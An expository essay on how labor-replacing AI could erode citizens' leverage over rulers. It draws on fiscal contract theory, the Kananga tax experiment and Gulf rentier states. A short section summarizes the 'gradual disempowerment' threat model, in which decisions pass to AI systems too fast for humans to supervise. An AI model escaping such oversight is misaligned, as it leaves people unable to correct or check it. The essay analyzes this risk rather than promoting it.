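# Loss of Citizen Leverage When Human Labor Becomes Economically Unnecessary

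## What gives ordinary people leverage, and why AI might remove it

Citizen leverage is the ability of ordinary people to get things from rulers or elites by threatening to withhold what those groups need. Governments need revenue, workers, soldiers and a population that mostly obeys the law, and companies need staff and customers. Ordinary people supply nearly all of this, so they can ask in return for wages, schools, pensions and a say in who governs.

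Two recent works argued that AI able to replace human labor would end this dependence and remove much of the incentive to look after the population. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of online essays, compared the prospect to life under governments funded by oil. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) described a wider loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without a sudden takeover by machines or anyone else. Both works rest on the older idea that rulers treat people better when they need them.

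### The sources of leverage

Taxes are the clearest example. A government that depends on taxing its citizens' incomes loses money when they earn less, hide what they earn or refuse to pay, and it cannot inspect every business. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the most basic functions of a democratic state rely on widespread voluntary compliance.

Work gives people leverage because they can stop doing it, either together in a strike or individually by leaving for a better employer. Drago and Laine illustrate the power to leave with the free meals and laundry that Silicon Valley companies have offered their staff. A laundry service might keep a programmer from going to a rival, even though nobody expects it to multiply revenue.

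Rulers also need people to fight and to enforce the law. Soldiers and police can refuse an order, and a government that badly mistreats the groups it recruits them from risks losing their protection. Consumers have leverage because companies need buyers. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP in the figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite, and a boycott withholds some of it. Votes let people remove a government on a fixed date. Under a dictatorship with no unions, no real elections and little taxation, people can still threaten to revolt.

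Votes differ from the other sources of leverage because they withhold nothing that a ruler materially needs. They bind because officials, soldiers and defeated politicians accept the count. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies building the technology he is worried about, claims in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that democracy is "backstopped" by the economy's need for the population as a whole, and that if this need goes, the implicit bargain may stop working. If he is right, votes lose force when people's work is no longer needed, but if law and habit give votes a force of their own, they may be the main leverage people have left. Much of the disagreement about citizen leverage is over whether votes have that independent force.

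Gene Sharp, an American theorist of nonviolent resistance, argues in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990) that rulers have no power of their own. In his account, their power comes from their authority, the number of people who help them, those people's skills, habits of obedience, property and money, and the ability to punish. All of these depend on cooperation that people can withdraw, including punishment, since somebody has to carry it out. Sharp adds that the more extensive and detailed a ruler's control is, the more helpers it takes.

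AI could overturn that last observation. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, an online essay, describes how watching a population once took many informants, police officers and analysts, who could read and process only so much, which limited surveillance. Software that reads everything removes both that limit and the need for informants.

The same essay hypothesizes that citizens have had unusual leverage since industrialization because factories gathered workers in cities where they could organize, states widened their tax bases, and mass armies required enormous sacrifices. It acknowledges that no single accepted theory explains which of these developments brought about democracy. The hypothesis is plausible. It is also worrying, because the leverage people now take for granted could be specific to one stage of technology.

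### When a ruler gives way

A simple inequality helps in thinking about all these sources at once. It is the author's own illustration and comes from no published model. A ruler concedes when

p × L > C

where p is the chance that a refusal holds, L is the loss that it causes if it does, and C is the cost of conceding.

Suppose workers threaten a general strike that would cut a year's output by 40%, and the ruler thinks it has a 25% chance of holding. The expected loss is 0.25 × 40%, or 10% of output. The strikers want a health service that costs 6% of output, so the ruler pays for it. Now suppose AI can do three quarters of the work that the strikers withdraw. The strikers are as determined and well organized as before, so the chance that the strike holds is still 25%, but it would now cut output by only 10%. The expected loss falls to 2.5%, which is less than the health service costs, so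 the ruler can wait out the strike.

With these numbers, the ruler has no reason to concede once AI can cover 40% of the withdrawn work, well short of three quarters, because the loss is then 24% of output and a quarter of that is 6%. Citizens would still have some leverage after AI takes over three quarters of the work, since a demand costing 2% of output would still succeed.

Citizens can also lose leverage without automation. If surveillance lets the police find the organizers early, and this halves the chance that a strike holds to 12.5%, the ruler's expected loss falls to 5%. That is less than the 6% cost of the health service, so the ruler refuses, even though the economy still needs every worker. A ruler who fears overthrow, however, may count the loss from a revolt as 100%, in which case any chance of success above 6% outweighs the cost of the health service. The threat of revolt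 can therefore move rulers who need very little from their people, and anything that lowers the odds of a successful revolt matters a great deal.

The inequality leaves out a lot, including what rulers lose by using repression, what they believe in, and the fact that a ruler usually faces several groups who want different things. The closest scholarly model is more careful. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) describes a game between a government and a citizen from whom it has just taken something, say by raising a tax. The citizen can put up with it (loyalty), protest at some loss to herself (voice), or change her behavior to escape the harm (exit). Exit covers emigration, moving money, working less and voting for the other side. A government that keeps a citizen loyal gains something extra, such as her political support or continued investment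 in the economy.

Clark and colleagues solve the game backward from the last move. The government ignores a citizen with nowhere better to go because it knows she will stay loyal anyway. It responds to a citizen with a real exit only if her loyalty is worth more to it than the benefit it took from her. Suppose the benefit is worth 1. If her loyalty is worth 1.5, the government gives the benefit back, because keeping her loyalty leaves it with 1.5 and losing her leaves it with 1. If her loyalty is worth 0.5, the government keeps the benefit and lets her go. Clark and colleagues call a government "dependent" if it values her loyalty more than the benefit and "autonomous" if it does not, so a citizen has leverage only when she has a real exit and the government is dependent.

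Clark and colleagues use East Germany as their example of a missing exit. The regime looked stable and fairly independent of its people until May 1989, when Hungary opened its border with Austria and East Germans could leave. Protests followed in Leipzig and East Berlin, and the government gave way, which showed that it had depended on its citizens. AI would affect the other half of the condition, the government's dependence. Clark and colleagues do not discuss this, but in their terms labor-replacing AI lowers the value of citizens' loyalty and can turn a dependent government into an autonomous one, even if citizens remain as free to strike, emigrate or vote as before.

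An extension of the game lets the government decide whether to take the benefit at all. A government that depends on its citizens never takes it if they have a real exit option, so those citizens never have to protest. The strongest leverage therefore leaves almost no trace, and counting strikes or demonstrations is a poor way to find out whether people still have any. The model assumes that citizens can already act together, whereas p in the inequality above represents the difficulty of doing so. Sharp's requirement for p is demanding because refusal has to be widespread and people have to keep it up while the government punishes them for it.

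### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine's comparison with oil depends on the idea of rent, which is the income from controlling something scarce, minus the cost of producing it. If a barrel of oil costs $15 to pump and sells for $70, the owner of the field collects $55 in rent. A rentier state lives mainly on rents, usually from oil, rather than on taxes. Drago and Laine argue that such states tend to neglect their people because better schools bring in no more money, though there are large exceptions, including Norway and Oman. They expect advanced AI to be more like oil than like the plow or the computer, because building it takes immense capital, a few companies and governments will probably control it, and whoever earns the rents will not need a productive population.

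Put as premises, the reasoning in *The Intelligence Curse* runs as follows:

1. Powerful actors, meaning states, corporations and bureaucracies with large resources, invest in people for two reasons. People offer "a return on investment, usually through taxes or profits", or they affect those actors' "ability to retain power", through votes or credible threats.
2. Labor-replacing AI, meaning AI and robots that can do most paid work at least as well and as cheaply as people, supplies the return instead.
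3. AI also weakens threats to power. A state with advanced AI could spot nearly every serious threat, and cheap autonomous drones could leave an armed uprising with no chance.
4. So powerful actors "lose their incentives to invest in people", and the investment stops.

Drago and Laine illustrate the claim about returns with an imagined large company. In the 2000s the company bought laptops for its analysts, which made them more productive. It still needed the analysts, because nobody could hand a laptop a task in plain English. Then, in 2030, an AI company releases a system that works 20% faster and 10% better than any junior employee and costs $10,000 a year, a saving of at least 80%. The company stops hiring juniors and later lays some off, and if it hesitates, a competitor does the same. Drago and Laine call this "pyramid replacement" because it starts at the bottom of the organization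 chart and moves up. They note that regulation, unions, skeptical managers and high costs could all slow it, and that some jobs are much easier to automate than others. They say the idea of a company with no human employees is the most speculative part.

People often reply that some jobs will always go to humans because customers prefer them. Drago and Laine accept that parents, for instance, will want human teachers, but argue that this won't help, because a state that gains nothing from educated workers no longer has a reason to fund schools.

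The labor share, the fraction of national income paid for work rather than for owning capital, is a useful gauge for the premise about returns. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60% in the United States and say it has stayed there for over a century, though *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* refers to a declining global share. Labor-replacing AI would push it toward zero. A falling share need not make workers poorer. If output doubles while the labor share drops from 60% to 40%, total pay rises by a third. The share also doesn't measure how much a strike would hurt, because machines stop when the workers who run them do. For example, the small group that keeps power stations running can have a lot of leverage while earning a tiny fraction of national income.

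How much rent AI will yield is a separate question from whether it replaces workers. *The Intelligence Curse* predicts that AI companies will become "the new rentiers", taking a cut of all economic activity, but that depends on how many companies compete. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models a monopolist that raises the price of AI and so slows its adoption, with the gains split between workers and monopoly rents. In that model, restoring competition by capping the price or taxing away the whole profit always leaves workers whose skills complement AI better off after taxes. If several companies sell near-identical systems, there may be little rent to collect. But AI can do a striker's work equally well whether ten competing firms sell it cheaply or one sells it at a high price, so competition changes who gets rich but does little for workers whose labor is no longer needed.

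The argument's opening premise is the easiest part to attack, because it treats return and power as the only reasons anyone invests in people. Drago and Laine give three explanations for why states have come to care more about their populations over the past few centuries: moral change since the Enlightenment, growing wealth, and incentives. They think AI will greatly increase wealth, affect morals in complicated ways, and destroy the incentives. It would be more accurate to conclude from this that investment in people loses its most dependable support than that it stops. *The Intelligence Curse* also says that an incentive for society to move in some direction does not make the outcome certain, since cultures and institutions have a lot of inertia.

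The evidence for the theory that people do better when rulers need more of them comes from long-run history. One example, taken from a paper by MacInnes and co-authors on competition between states, is about ancient warfare. Bronze weapons were effective but bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield and power became centralized. Iron allowed states to arm a large part of the population, massed infantry replaced the charioteers, and economic inequality fell. The example fits the theory well, but it was chosen to fit and the changes took generations, so it cannot settle how a modern democracy would behave over a decade or two.

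The premise about threats to power applies mostly to autocracies. Drago and Laine acknowledge that fear of revolt has led some oil monarchies to build welfare states, but they argue that a regime that buys off its people can always return to repression, and that AI would make this easier. They are less pessimistic about democracies. They think strong institutions can keep a valuable resource benefiting the public and that democracy is probably a precondition for escaping the resource curse, although few states are governed as well as Norway.

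### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want because people influence them in two ways. Explicit influence is deliberate, such as voting, choosing what to buy, striking or boycotting. Implicit influence comes from the fact that these systems need people in order to run. A city dweller can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, scientists, drivers and baristas all went to work, mostly for their own reasons, and because she has money, which she probably earned by working too. Nobody had to plan it or vote for it. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit influence matters more but gets less notice, since nobody has ever seen what happens without it.

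AI would weaken both kinds of leverage. A strike loses force if the employer can use AI workers instead, and a boycott loses force if households have less to spend. An economy in which machines produce the goods and make more and more of the decisions no longer has to satisfy people to keep running. The state's tax revenue, security forces and legal system also come to depend less on human participation. On this account, this could happen without a plot or malicious AI, because companies and governments automate to keep up with their rivals, and those who hold back lose ground.

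"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may stay rich in absolute terms, through owning capital or through public payments, but they direct a shrinking part of the economy. Elections continue, crime falls and services improve, while officials increasingly base their decisions on AI advice that neither they nor the voters can properly check. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy because AI operations outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and the state treats them as a nuisance. The paper compares people in such an economy to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

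One objection is that the state could tax AI and pay people who lose their wages. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this would move the problem to the state without solving it. People who used to fund the state would live on its payments, so the state would gain leverage over them just as they lost most of their leverage over it. This answer is reasonable, but it depends on political rights resting mainly on tax payments.

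Drago and Laine worry mainly that a few people will end up with everything. Kulveit and colleagues worry that even those few may not stay in charge, because firms and governments will hand decisions to AI systems that work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise. The rich and powerful would then also have reason to fear the process, which might make them easier to enlist against it. Evidence for the full process is thin. Kulveit and colleagues reason from incentives and from comparisons with cases such as rentier states, and they do not estimate how likely the outcome is. They do propose ways to track it, including the labor share, the fraction of major corporate decisions made by AI, and the complexity of legislation.

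### AI that could do this does not yet exist

This argument depends on AI that can do most paid work at least as well and as cheaply as people, and no AI, with or without robots, can do that yet. Drago and Laine define labor-replacing AI more strictly, as AI that leaves human work on the vast majority of tasks with no more than a trivial market value. In the first version of his essay *The Intelligence Curse*, since superseded, Drago assumed such AI would arrive and expected the curse to begin only once it was widely available. Amodei calls AI a "general labor substitute", but he too describes systems that could do most or all jobs as still to come, and he expects companies to take longer to adopt them than the technology takes to arrive.

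AI may not remove this leverage. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, describes three views of AI's effect on jobs: it hollows them out, reshapes them gradually, or creates entirely new ones. It may do all three at once. Only hollowing out leads directly to a loss of leverage, because reshaped and new jobs can leave workers as necessary as before, or more so.

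Economists also argue from comparative advantage that even if AI is better than people at everything, its advantage will vary by task, and people can specialize where it is smallest. Amodei doubts that this protects them. If AI is thousands of times more productive, he says, even tiny transaction costs could make trade with humans not worthwhile, and wages could be very low anyway. The argument is weaker for leverage than for employment. Comparative advantage might keep everyone in work, but if all that work adds up to 1% of output, the ruler would lose only that 1% in a general strike.

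Leverage could also shrink long before AI meets anyone's definition of labor-replacing, because refusing to work causes less loss with each task that machines can take over. The timing of any response therefore matters, since people need leverage to win the laws that might replace it. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues for taxing tokens, the small units of text in which AI companies meter use. It recommends that legislatures pass the tax early, while governments still have a reason to want it.

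## How a state's need for taxes gives taxpayers a say

A fiscal contract is an exchange in which rulers give taxpayers a say in government, or services, in return for taxes. It is an unsigned agreement that rulers and taxpayers reach after years of demands, evasion and refusal. Many historians and political scientists use the idea to explain why parliaments exist. Researchers have also tested parts of the theory by experiment, in one case by randomizing which neighborhoods a government taxed.

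### The bargain

According to Moore's *No representation without taxation*, foreign aid and income from natural resources are the only large alternatives to taxes for today's governments. A ruler with neither has to tax the population. Soldiers can collect the taxes, but they need pay, may keep some of what they collect, and find only what people have failed to hide. Merchants can also ship their stock to another port, and farmers can bury grain or plant less the next year. At some point it becomes cheaper to offer people something for paying willingly, such as lower rates, protection, or a vote on how much the ruler may raise and for what.

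The right to vote on taxes helps taxpayers hold a ruler to other promises. A ruler who already has the money can break those promises, but will need more money next year, and an assembly that must approve each new tax can then refuse. Moore calls parliaments' rights over the budget the historical base of democracy.

Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, turned this reasoning into a model. A government that wants revenue may defer to citizens' policy preferences to make them more willing to pay, and citizens may get a better bargain the more mobile their assets are. A stripped-down version, much simpler than their model, shows why. Suppose a concession, say a peace treaty that keeps trade open, is worth a fraction v of their income to taxpayers. Let e be the elasticity of the tax base, meaning the percentage by which it grows when staying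 and paying becomes 1% more attractive. The concession raises revenue by a fraction of about e × v, so the ruler grants it when

e × v > c

where c is the cost of the concession as a fraction of revenue.

Suppose a concession is worth 10% of income to taxpayers and costs the ruler 5% of revenue. Landowners can't move their land, so the elasticity of their tax base might be 0.2. Conceding to them would raise revenue by only 2%, less than the 5% cost, so the ruler refuses. Merchants with an elasticity of 2 would bring in about 20% more, so the ruler grants them the concession. Mobility also protects merchants from high rates. If the tax base is proportional to (1 − t)^e, where t is the tax rate and e is the elasticity, revenue peaks at t = 1/(1 + e), which is 83% for the landowners and 33% for the merchants.

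In this model, people gain influence by being able to escape taxation, and being numerous or paying a lot of tax is not enough. A peasant majority tied to its land could pay most of the taxes and still have no say in policy. Bates and Lien say their analysis helps explain the limits of democracy as well as its origins, because it shows how particular parts of the private sector can gain control over public policy.

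The model also shows an advantage that taxes have over strikes as a source of leverage. A strike needs many people to act together, but each merchant can move goods abroad just to avoid a tax, and the ruler loses the revenue anyway. Merchants still need some organization to turn that loss into a parliament, but the pressure on the ruler builds without it.

### War, debt and parliaments

The usual historical example is early modern Europe. Rulers there lived on rents from land, sales of public offices and profits from minting coins until the cost of war outgrew these sources. Most of them then began to tax more people more systematically. The American sociologist Charles Tilly argued in a 1985 essay that authorities made concessions when ordinary people resisted taxation vigorously. Representative institutions were partly a by-product of paying for war.

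The best-known account of how taxpayers gained a say in England is a 1989 paper by the economist Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast. For much of the seventeenth century the crown tried to raise money without Parliament's agreement, and taxpayers refused to pay, which made its financial crises worse. The revolution of 1688 gave Parliament much more power over the crown, and in return its members agreed to provide enough tax revenue. Lenders also became willing to lend the government far more, since Parliament, which would have to raise the taxes to repay them, now had a say in the government's decisions. Giving up power therefore let the crown spend much more. By North and Weingast's figures, government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697.

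Only a small, propertied minority could vote for Parliament in 1688, however, so the settlement looks more like the merchants' treaty than a bargain with the population.

Boucoyannis (2015), in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, finds that representation emerged where the state was already strong, and that it began as a legal obligation because kings could compel their subjects to attend assemblies. She argues that scholars have the link between state strength and representation backward when they say that weak kings had to grant rights to get money. She thinks the condition that mattered was the state's ability to tax its most powerful subjects.

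In *Taxation and the Coercive Origins of Consent and Representation* (2013), Boucoyannis also disputes the American case, the source of the slogan about taxation without representation. She points out that the colonists never got representation by making their taxes conditional on it. Instead, they overthrew the British government and then drew on existing institutions.

These objections weaken the claim that needing money is enough to make a ruler share power. They are compatible with a narrower claim, that rulers tend to consult the people whose money they depend on when they can neither ignore nor easily rob them. France provides evidence for both sides. The crown taxed its peasants for generations while largely exempting the nobility, and after 1614 it summoned no national assembly until 1789. It did so then because it was close to bankruptcy.

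### A tax experiment in Kananga

Historical cases can't show what would have happened without the tax. The economist Jonathan Weigel came closer to showing this in Kananga, a city of about a million people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 2015 the national government split up the country's provinces, and the provincial government based in Kananga lost a diamond-rich territory and, by its finance minister's account, 40% of its revenue. The governor turned to a property tax that the province had almost never enforced, which is roughly what the theory predicts when a government loses natural resources.

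*The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel, 2020) describes how the government divided the city into 431 neighborhoods and picked 253 at random for the first round. Collectors there went from door to door, wrote a taxpayer number on each house and asked for the tax. It was about $2 a year for roughly 90% of owners, or about a day's income for the median household. In the other neighborhoods, owners were still supposed to pay at the tax ministry, and almost none did. A fifth of properties in both groups received leaflets about the campaign beforehand, to separate the effect of a collector's visit from that of hearing about the tax. Violence later prevented surveys in one district, which left 356 neighborhoods for the analysis.

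The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. Weigel then measured whether people wanted a say. The provincial government held five public meetings on taxes and spending, and it collected anonymous evaluations of its performance in a locked box downtown. The average participant gave up about a day's household income in fares and time.

| Action | Untaxed neighborhoods | Effect of the campaign |
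|---|---|---|
| Attended a meeting | 17% | +4.5 percentage points |
| Submitted an evaluation | 9.9% | +2.4 points |
| Did at least one of these | 16% | +5.0 points |
| Did both | 3.5% | +2.7 points |

The figures for evaluations and for the two combined measures come from 2,913 people. The figures for meetings come from the 1,934 people who received invitations before the government canceled further meetings because of the violence. These measurements were taken an average of eight months after the collectors' work, and the effect showed no sign of fading.

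Weigel considers several reasons why taxed people might participate more. One is that paying made them feel entitled to something, but payers were no more likely to participate than registered owners who didn't pay, and 86% of the participants in taxed neighborhoods had avoided the tax. Another is that the campaign showed people that the government was more capable than they had thought, which made influencing it seem more worthwhile. People in taxed neighborhoods did come to think that the government knew more about them and collected more revenue, but households visited several times participated no more than those visited once.

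Bargaining best explains why the tax campaign raised participation. About a third of the comments at the meetings demanded better government in exchange for taxes. "Erosion threatens our neighborhoods, and the government does nothing," one person said, "so why should we pay?" The question was a threat because the person could still refuse to pay. But bargaining can't be the whole explanation, because some people came who had already paid and had nothing left to withhold that year. The evidence on motives is also weaker than the evidence that the campaign raised participation, because the neighborhoods collectors visited were chosen at random but the people who paid were not.

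An effect of five percentage points is modest in absolute terms but large relative to a starting level of 16%. The bigger limitation is that Weigel measured only what citizens did, not how the government responded. The experiment supports the part of the fiscal contract in which taxed people demand more, but it doesn't test whether rulers then make concessions, which citizens' leverage depends on.

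Weigel infers that governments may avoid taxes that would make them more democratic. All the registered households became more politically active, including the many that paid nothing, so the government faced a lot of extra scrutiny for a tax that brought in just under 5% of provincial revenue. A government that expects this reaction may prefer taxes on trade and consumption, which people pay through higher prices rather than to a collector at the door.

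### Does it matter where the money comes from?

The fiscal contract implies that people watch a government more closely when it spends their own money than when it spends a windfall. Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, tested this with 1,863 people in Indonesia through a public awareness campaign, varying what participants learned about the source of government revenue and how much other information they received. Citizens were more motivated to monitor and punish governments when they paid taxes, according to the Center for Global Development's announcement of Paler's talk on the work, *Do Aid or Oil Revenue Windfalls Really Undermine Accountability?*

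Other researchers later reran her analysis with her data and code. FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a catalog of repeated studies, records that they reproduced seven of eight claims, four of them only approximately, and could not reproduce the eighth. Rerunning the analysis checks the calculations but gives little evidence of whether other Indonesians, or people elsewhere, would react the same way.

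Evidence from Africa is less favorable. *On Revenues and Accountability* (de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues, 2018) reports identical experiments on large, representative samples in Ghana and Uganda, and a similar one on more than 500 members of the two countries' parliaments. The experiments varied whether government money came from taxes, oil or foreign aid, and recorded whether citizens took action to monitor how the government spent it. The published version, *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* (2019), found that people were as ready to hold the government to account for oil and aid money as for taxes.

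*Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* suggests two reasons why people may demand as much accountability for oil and aid money as for taxes. Many people in developing countries pay tax mainly through value-added taxes, which are hard to notice in prices, so they may not feel that the money came from them. People may also feel that all public revenue belongs to them, whether it comes from oil or taxes.

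The Kananga result can also be right, because the experiments changed different things. Weigel compared people who had met a tax collector with people who hadn't. The Ghanaian and Ugandan participants only thought about different kinds of public money, and none of them gained or lost the power to refuse a payment. The studies suggest that a visible demand for money prompts people to act, while knowing that a budget comes from taxes may not. They also show that people can want accountability without being taxed. But those people may be unable to enforce it, because a Ugandan who objects to the use of oil money has no oil revenue to withhold.

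### Taxed but not represented

Many heavily taxed people have lived under autocracy. Prussia, which Tilly discusses, raised a large army from a fairly poor territory and developed a powerful military bureaucracy. The Soviet Union took a large share of national income, but mostly from state enterprises, through levies on their profits and a turnover tax included in shop prices. Its citizens paid a great deal but recognized little of it as tax. They had almost no way to refuse, so e in the simple formula above was close to zero.

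In *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?*, Ross (2004) asks whether a need for more tax revenue forces modern governments to democratize. He distinguishes the claim that people demand representation when taxes take more of their income from the claim that they demand it when taxes rise relative to the services they get back. Using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, he found support for the second claim but not the first. On this view, Denmark's high taxes cause little anger because they pay for many services, and a dictator can tax heavily without unrest if hospitals and schools keep pace.

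If people respond to a bad deal rather than to taxation itself, the theory's prediction changes. A government can quiet them by improving services or cutting taxes, without sharing power. Both are easier for a ruler with another source of money.

In 2005, Michael Herb, a political scientist who studies the Gulf monarchies, questioned the link between taxes and democracy by looking at states that live on rents. If taxes produce democracy, these states should be less democratic than they would be without rents. But rents also make a country richer, and richer countries tend to be more democratic, so Herb based his comparison on what these states' incomes would probably have been without rents. He found no consistent evidence that relying on rents had harmed democracy overall. His result concerns whole political systems, so it doesn't rule out the smaller effects on individual behavior that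 Weigel found.

Extending the vote may also lead to higher taxes, rather than the reverse. An early draft of the Kananga study, *Building State and Citizen*, notes that elites sometimes extend the vote to justify raising taxes for public works they want. Taxes and voting rights then grow together even though taxpayers didn't force the change. This is one reason comparisons across countries can't establish whether taxation gives taxpayers a say, and why the Kananga experiment is valuable despite its narrow scope.

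### If citizens stop being the tax base

Labor-replacing AI would cut the wages that governments tax. The simple formula can show what follows if citizens supply only a share s of revenue. The ruler then concedes to them when

s × e × v > c

Suppose citizens supply 80% of government revenue and want a reform that is worth 10% of their income to them and costs the government 2% of revenue. If their elasticity is 0.5, the reform increases the revenue they supply by 5%. Total revenue rises by 4%, which is more than the reform costs, so the government agrees. If citizens supply only 10% of revenue, the same reform raises total revenue by 0.5%, and the government refuses.

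According to fiscal contract theory, rulers who no longer depend on taxes from workers still have to bargain with whoever supplies their revenue. If a few AI companies supply it, the theory predicts that those companies will gain influence over policy. The more easily they can move elsewhere, the more influence they should have. How much revenue governments could get from them is a separate question.

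Ross's result suggests that voters might welcome a government that replaced wage taxes with AI revenue and kept its services going, because they would pay far less for the same services. Their demands for a say could then weaken just as they lost the means to insist on one. Those demands would probably revive if services later got worse, but by then a tax revolt would deprive the government of very little revenue.

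The theory is much less informative about whether people lose rights they already have. Tilly, North and Weingast, and Bates and Lien all tried to explain how taxpayers gained influence. Weigel studied people whom the state was taxing for the first time, and nobody has tested what happens when an established democracy stops taxing a randomly chosen half of its citizens. Parliaments now have the backing of constitutions, courts, parties, and voters who would be furious to lose them, and the fiscal contract theory doesn't predict how long that backing would last once the state's money comes from elsewhere. The Gulf monarchies and other states that have long governed without taxing their citizens' incomes are only a partial guide, because most of them never had powerful parliaments to lose.

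A government could also keep sending every household a tax bill after it stopped needing the money. Evidence from Kananga suggests this might keep people attending meetings and complaining about the roads. But it would give them no bargaining power, because the government could do without their payments.

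## Government without taxing citizens in the Gulf monarchies

Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have funded themselves for decades by exporting oil and gas. None of them taxes its citizens' wages, and the oil and gas industry needs few of those citizens as workers. Their citizens are the closest existing case of a population whose labor its rulers could do without. Yet they get free health care, free schooling and, in most cases, a government job if they want one, which is evidence against the idea that rulers neglect people they don't need.

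### Rentier state theory

The Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy introduced the idea of the rentier state in a 1970 essay about Iran. Every economy contains some rent, so the Egyptian economist Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, reserves the term for countries where rent predominates and comes from abroad. A domestic landlord depends on tenants who produce something, but foreign buyers of oil can support a country that produces little else. In a rentier state, only a few people generate the income, and the government receives most of it directly. A country that lives on tourism is not a rentier state if most of its people work to earn that income.

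The Arab oil states of the 1980s closely fitted the definition of a rentier state. Oil supplied more than 90% of their budget revenue, and no more than 2 or 3% of the labor force produced and distributed it. Beblawi argued that their budgets had become lists of promised spending on citizens who paid almost no tax, and that such citizens ask for much less say in government.

Giacomo Luciani contrasted states funded by domestic production with "allocation" states, which hand out income from abroad. In a passage quoted in Gray's *Towards a Theory of ‘Late Rentierism’ in the Arab States*, Luciani says of these states that allocation is "the only relationship that they need to have with their domestic economy". On this view, citizens give up a say in politics for a share of the money, and rulers spend some of the rest on police to deal with anyone who refuses.

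Beblawi asserted that low taxes keep people quiet, but he didn't test it. Experiments in Ghana and Uganda give reason to doubt this, since people there were as ready to hold their governments to account for oil money as for taxes. Gulf citizens may be quiet because they are content, because they are afraid, or because they have nothing to withhold from the government, and Beblawi's theory doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

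### How the money reaches citizens

In the early 1950s Kuwait's ruler, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim, began buying land from prominent families at prices that had little to do with its market value. Qatar and the Emirates copied him a decade or two later, while Saudi kings had been giving land away since the 1920s. When the Kuwaiti government allotted each citizen shares in new companies, people who didn't want theirs sold the right to buy them, using their citizenship certificates as proof. After an unofficial stock market in Kuwait crashed in 1982, the government compensated "small" investors, defined as anyone owed up to about $6.75 million.

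Public jobs reach far more people. Michael Herb's *The Wages of Oil* describes how Kuwaitis register with a civil service commission, which finds jobs for most of them and publishes their names in the newspapers. Between 1999 and 2006, about 98,000 eligible citizens applied and 78,000 got jobs. The number of new posts depends on the number of graduates rather than on what the ministries need, and some recruits reportedly arrive to find neither work nor a desk. Kuwait's parliament first investigated the problem in 1963. Pay depends more on oil income than on productivity. It averaged about $36,000 a year, tax-free, in 2007–2008, and dismissal is rare. Many citizens regard the salary as their share of the oil.

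The result is a labor market split by nationality. Public bodies and state-owned companies employed 92% of working Qataris in 2010 and 88% of working Emiratis in 2008. In Kuwait about 20% of working citizens had private employers around the same time, but the state paid part of the salary for many of them. Foreigners did most private-sector work. An Emirati minister estimated in 2006 that government employees worked 180 days a year and private employees 275.

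Some of this has changed, mostly in Saudi Arabia. Oil provided about 60% of the Saudi government's revenue in 2024, compared with roughly 90% in Kuwait. In Qatar, oil and gas together provided about 80%. The Saudi government has used hiring quotas to push citizens into private companies, which now employ more than two million of them. Foreigners still made up 42% of the Saudi population in the 2022 census. They are about 70% of the population in Kuwait and nearly 90% in Qatar and the Emirates.

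A public job gives its holder less leverage than a job the employer needs done. If a ministry has three clerks for every clerk's worth of work, a strike by half of them may not delay anything. But citizens also staff the police and the army, and rulers need those people to obey, so the Gulf monarchies are only a partial example of rulers who don't need their citizens.

### Buying people off or neglecting them

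Scholars of oil states disagree about how rulers will treat people whose taxes they don't need. Followers of Beblawi and Luciani expect rulers to buy off the population with generous services. Economists who model rulers' incentives expect neglect, because schools and clinics bring an oil-rich ruler little extra revenue and healthy, educated people make more capable opponents.

*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) points out that some resource-rich states provide generous welfare and others do not. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each was then ruled by a single autocrat for decades.

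| Deaths of young children per 1,000 live births | 1971 | 2010 | Regional average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | 159 | 9 | 32 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 | 89 |

Deaths among young children fell by about 150 per 1,000 in both countries, a drop of 94% in Oman and 59% in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog call Oman's figures child mortality and Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality. If Equatorial Guinea's figures really leave out children who died after their first birthday, the true gap between the countries is wider.

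In Oman, oil money alone didn't produce the clinics. Sultan Said, who ruled when the oil began to flow in the 1960s, hated debt and distrusted schools. "This is why you lost India, you educated the people," he told British diplomats. In his 1968 budget, 75% of spending went to defense, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education.

By then he faced a rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar. It had begun in 1965, and in 1968 it became openly Marxist and aimed to take over the whole country. A second group began organizing in the cities and then attacked army targets in the north. In July 1970 the sultan's son Qaboos deposed him with British backing. Qaboos and the British both thought development was needed to prevent a revolution. The number of schoolchildren rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools rose from 3 to 68 by 1973. Qaboos also kept spending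 heavily on the army, which defeated the rebels by 1976.

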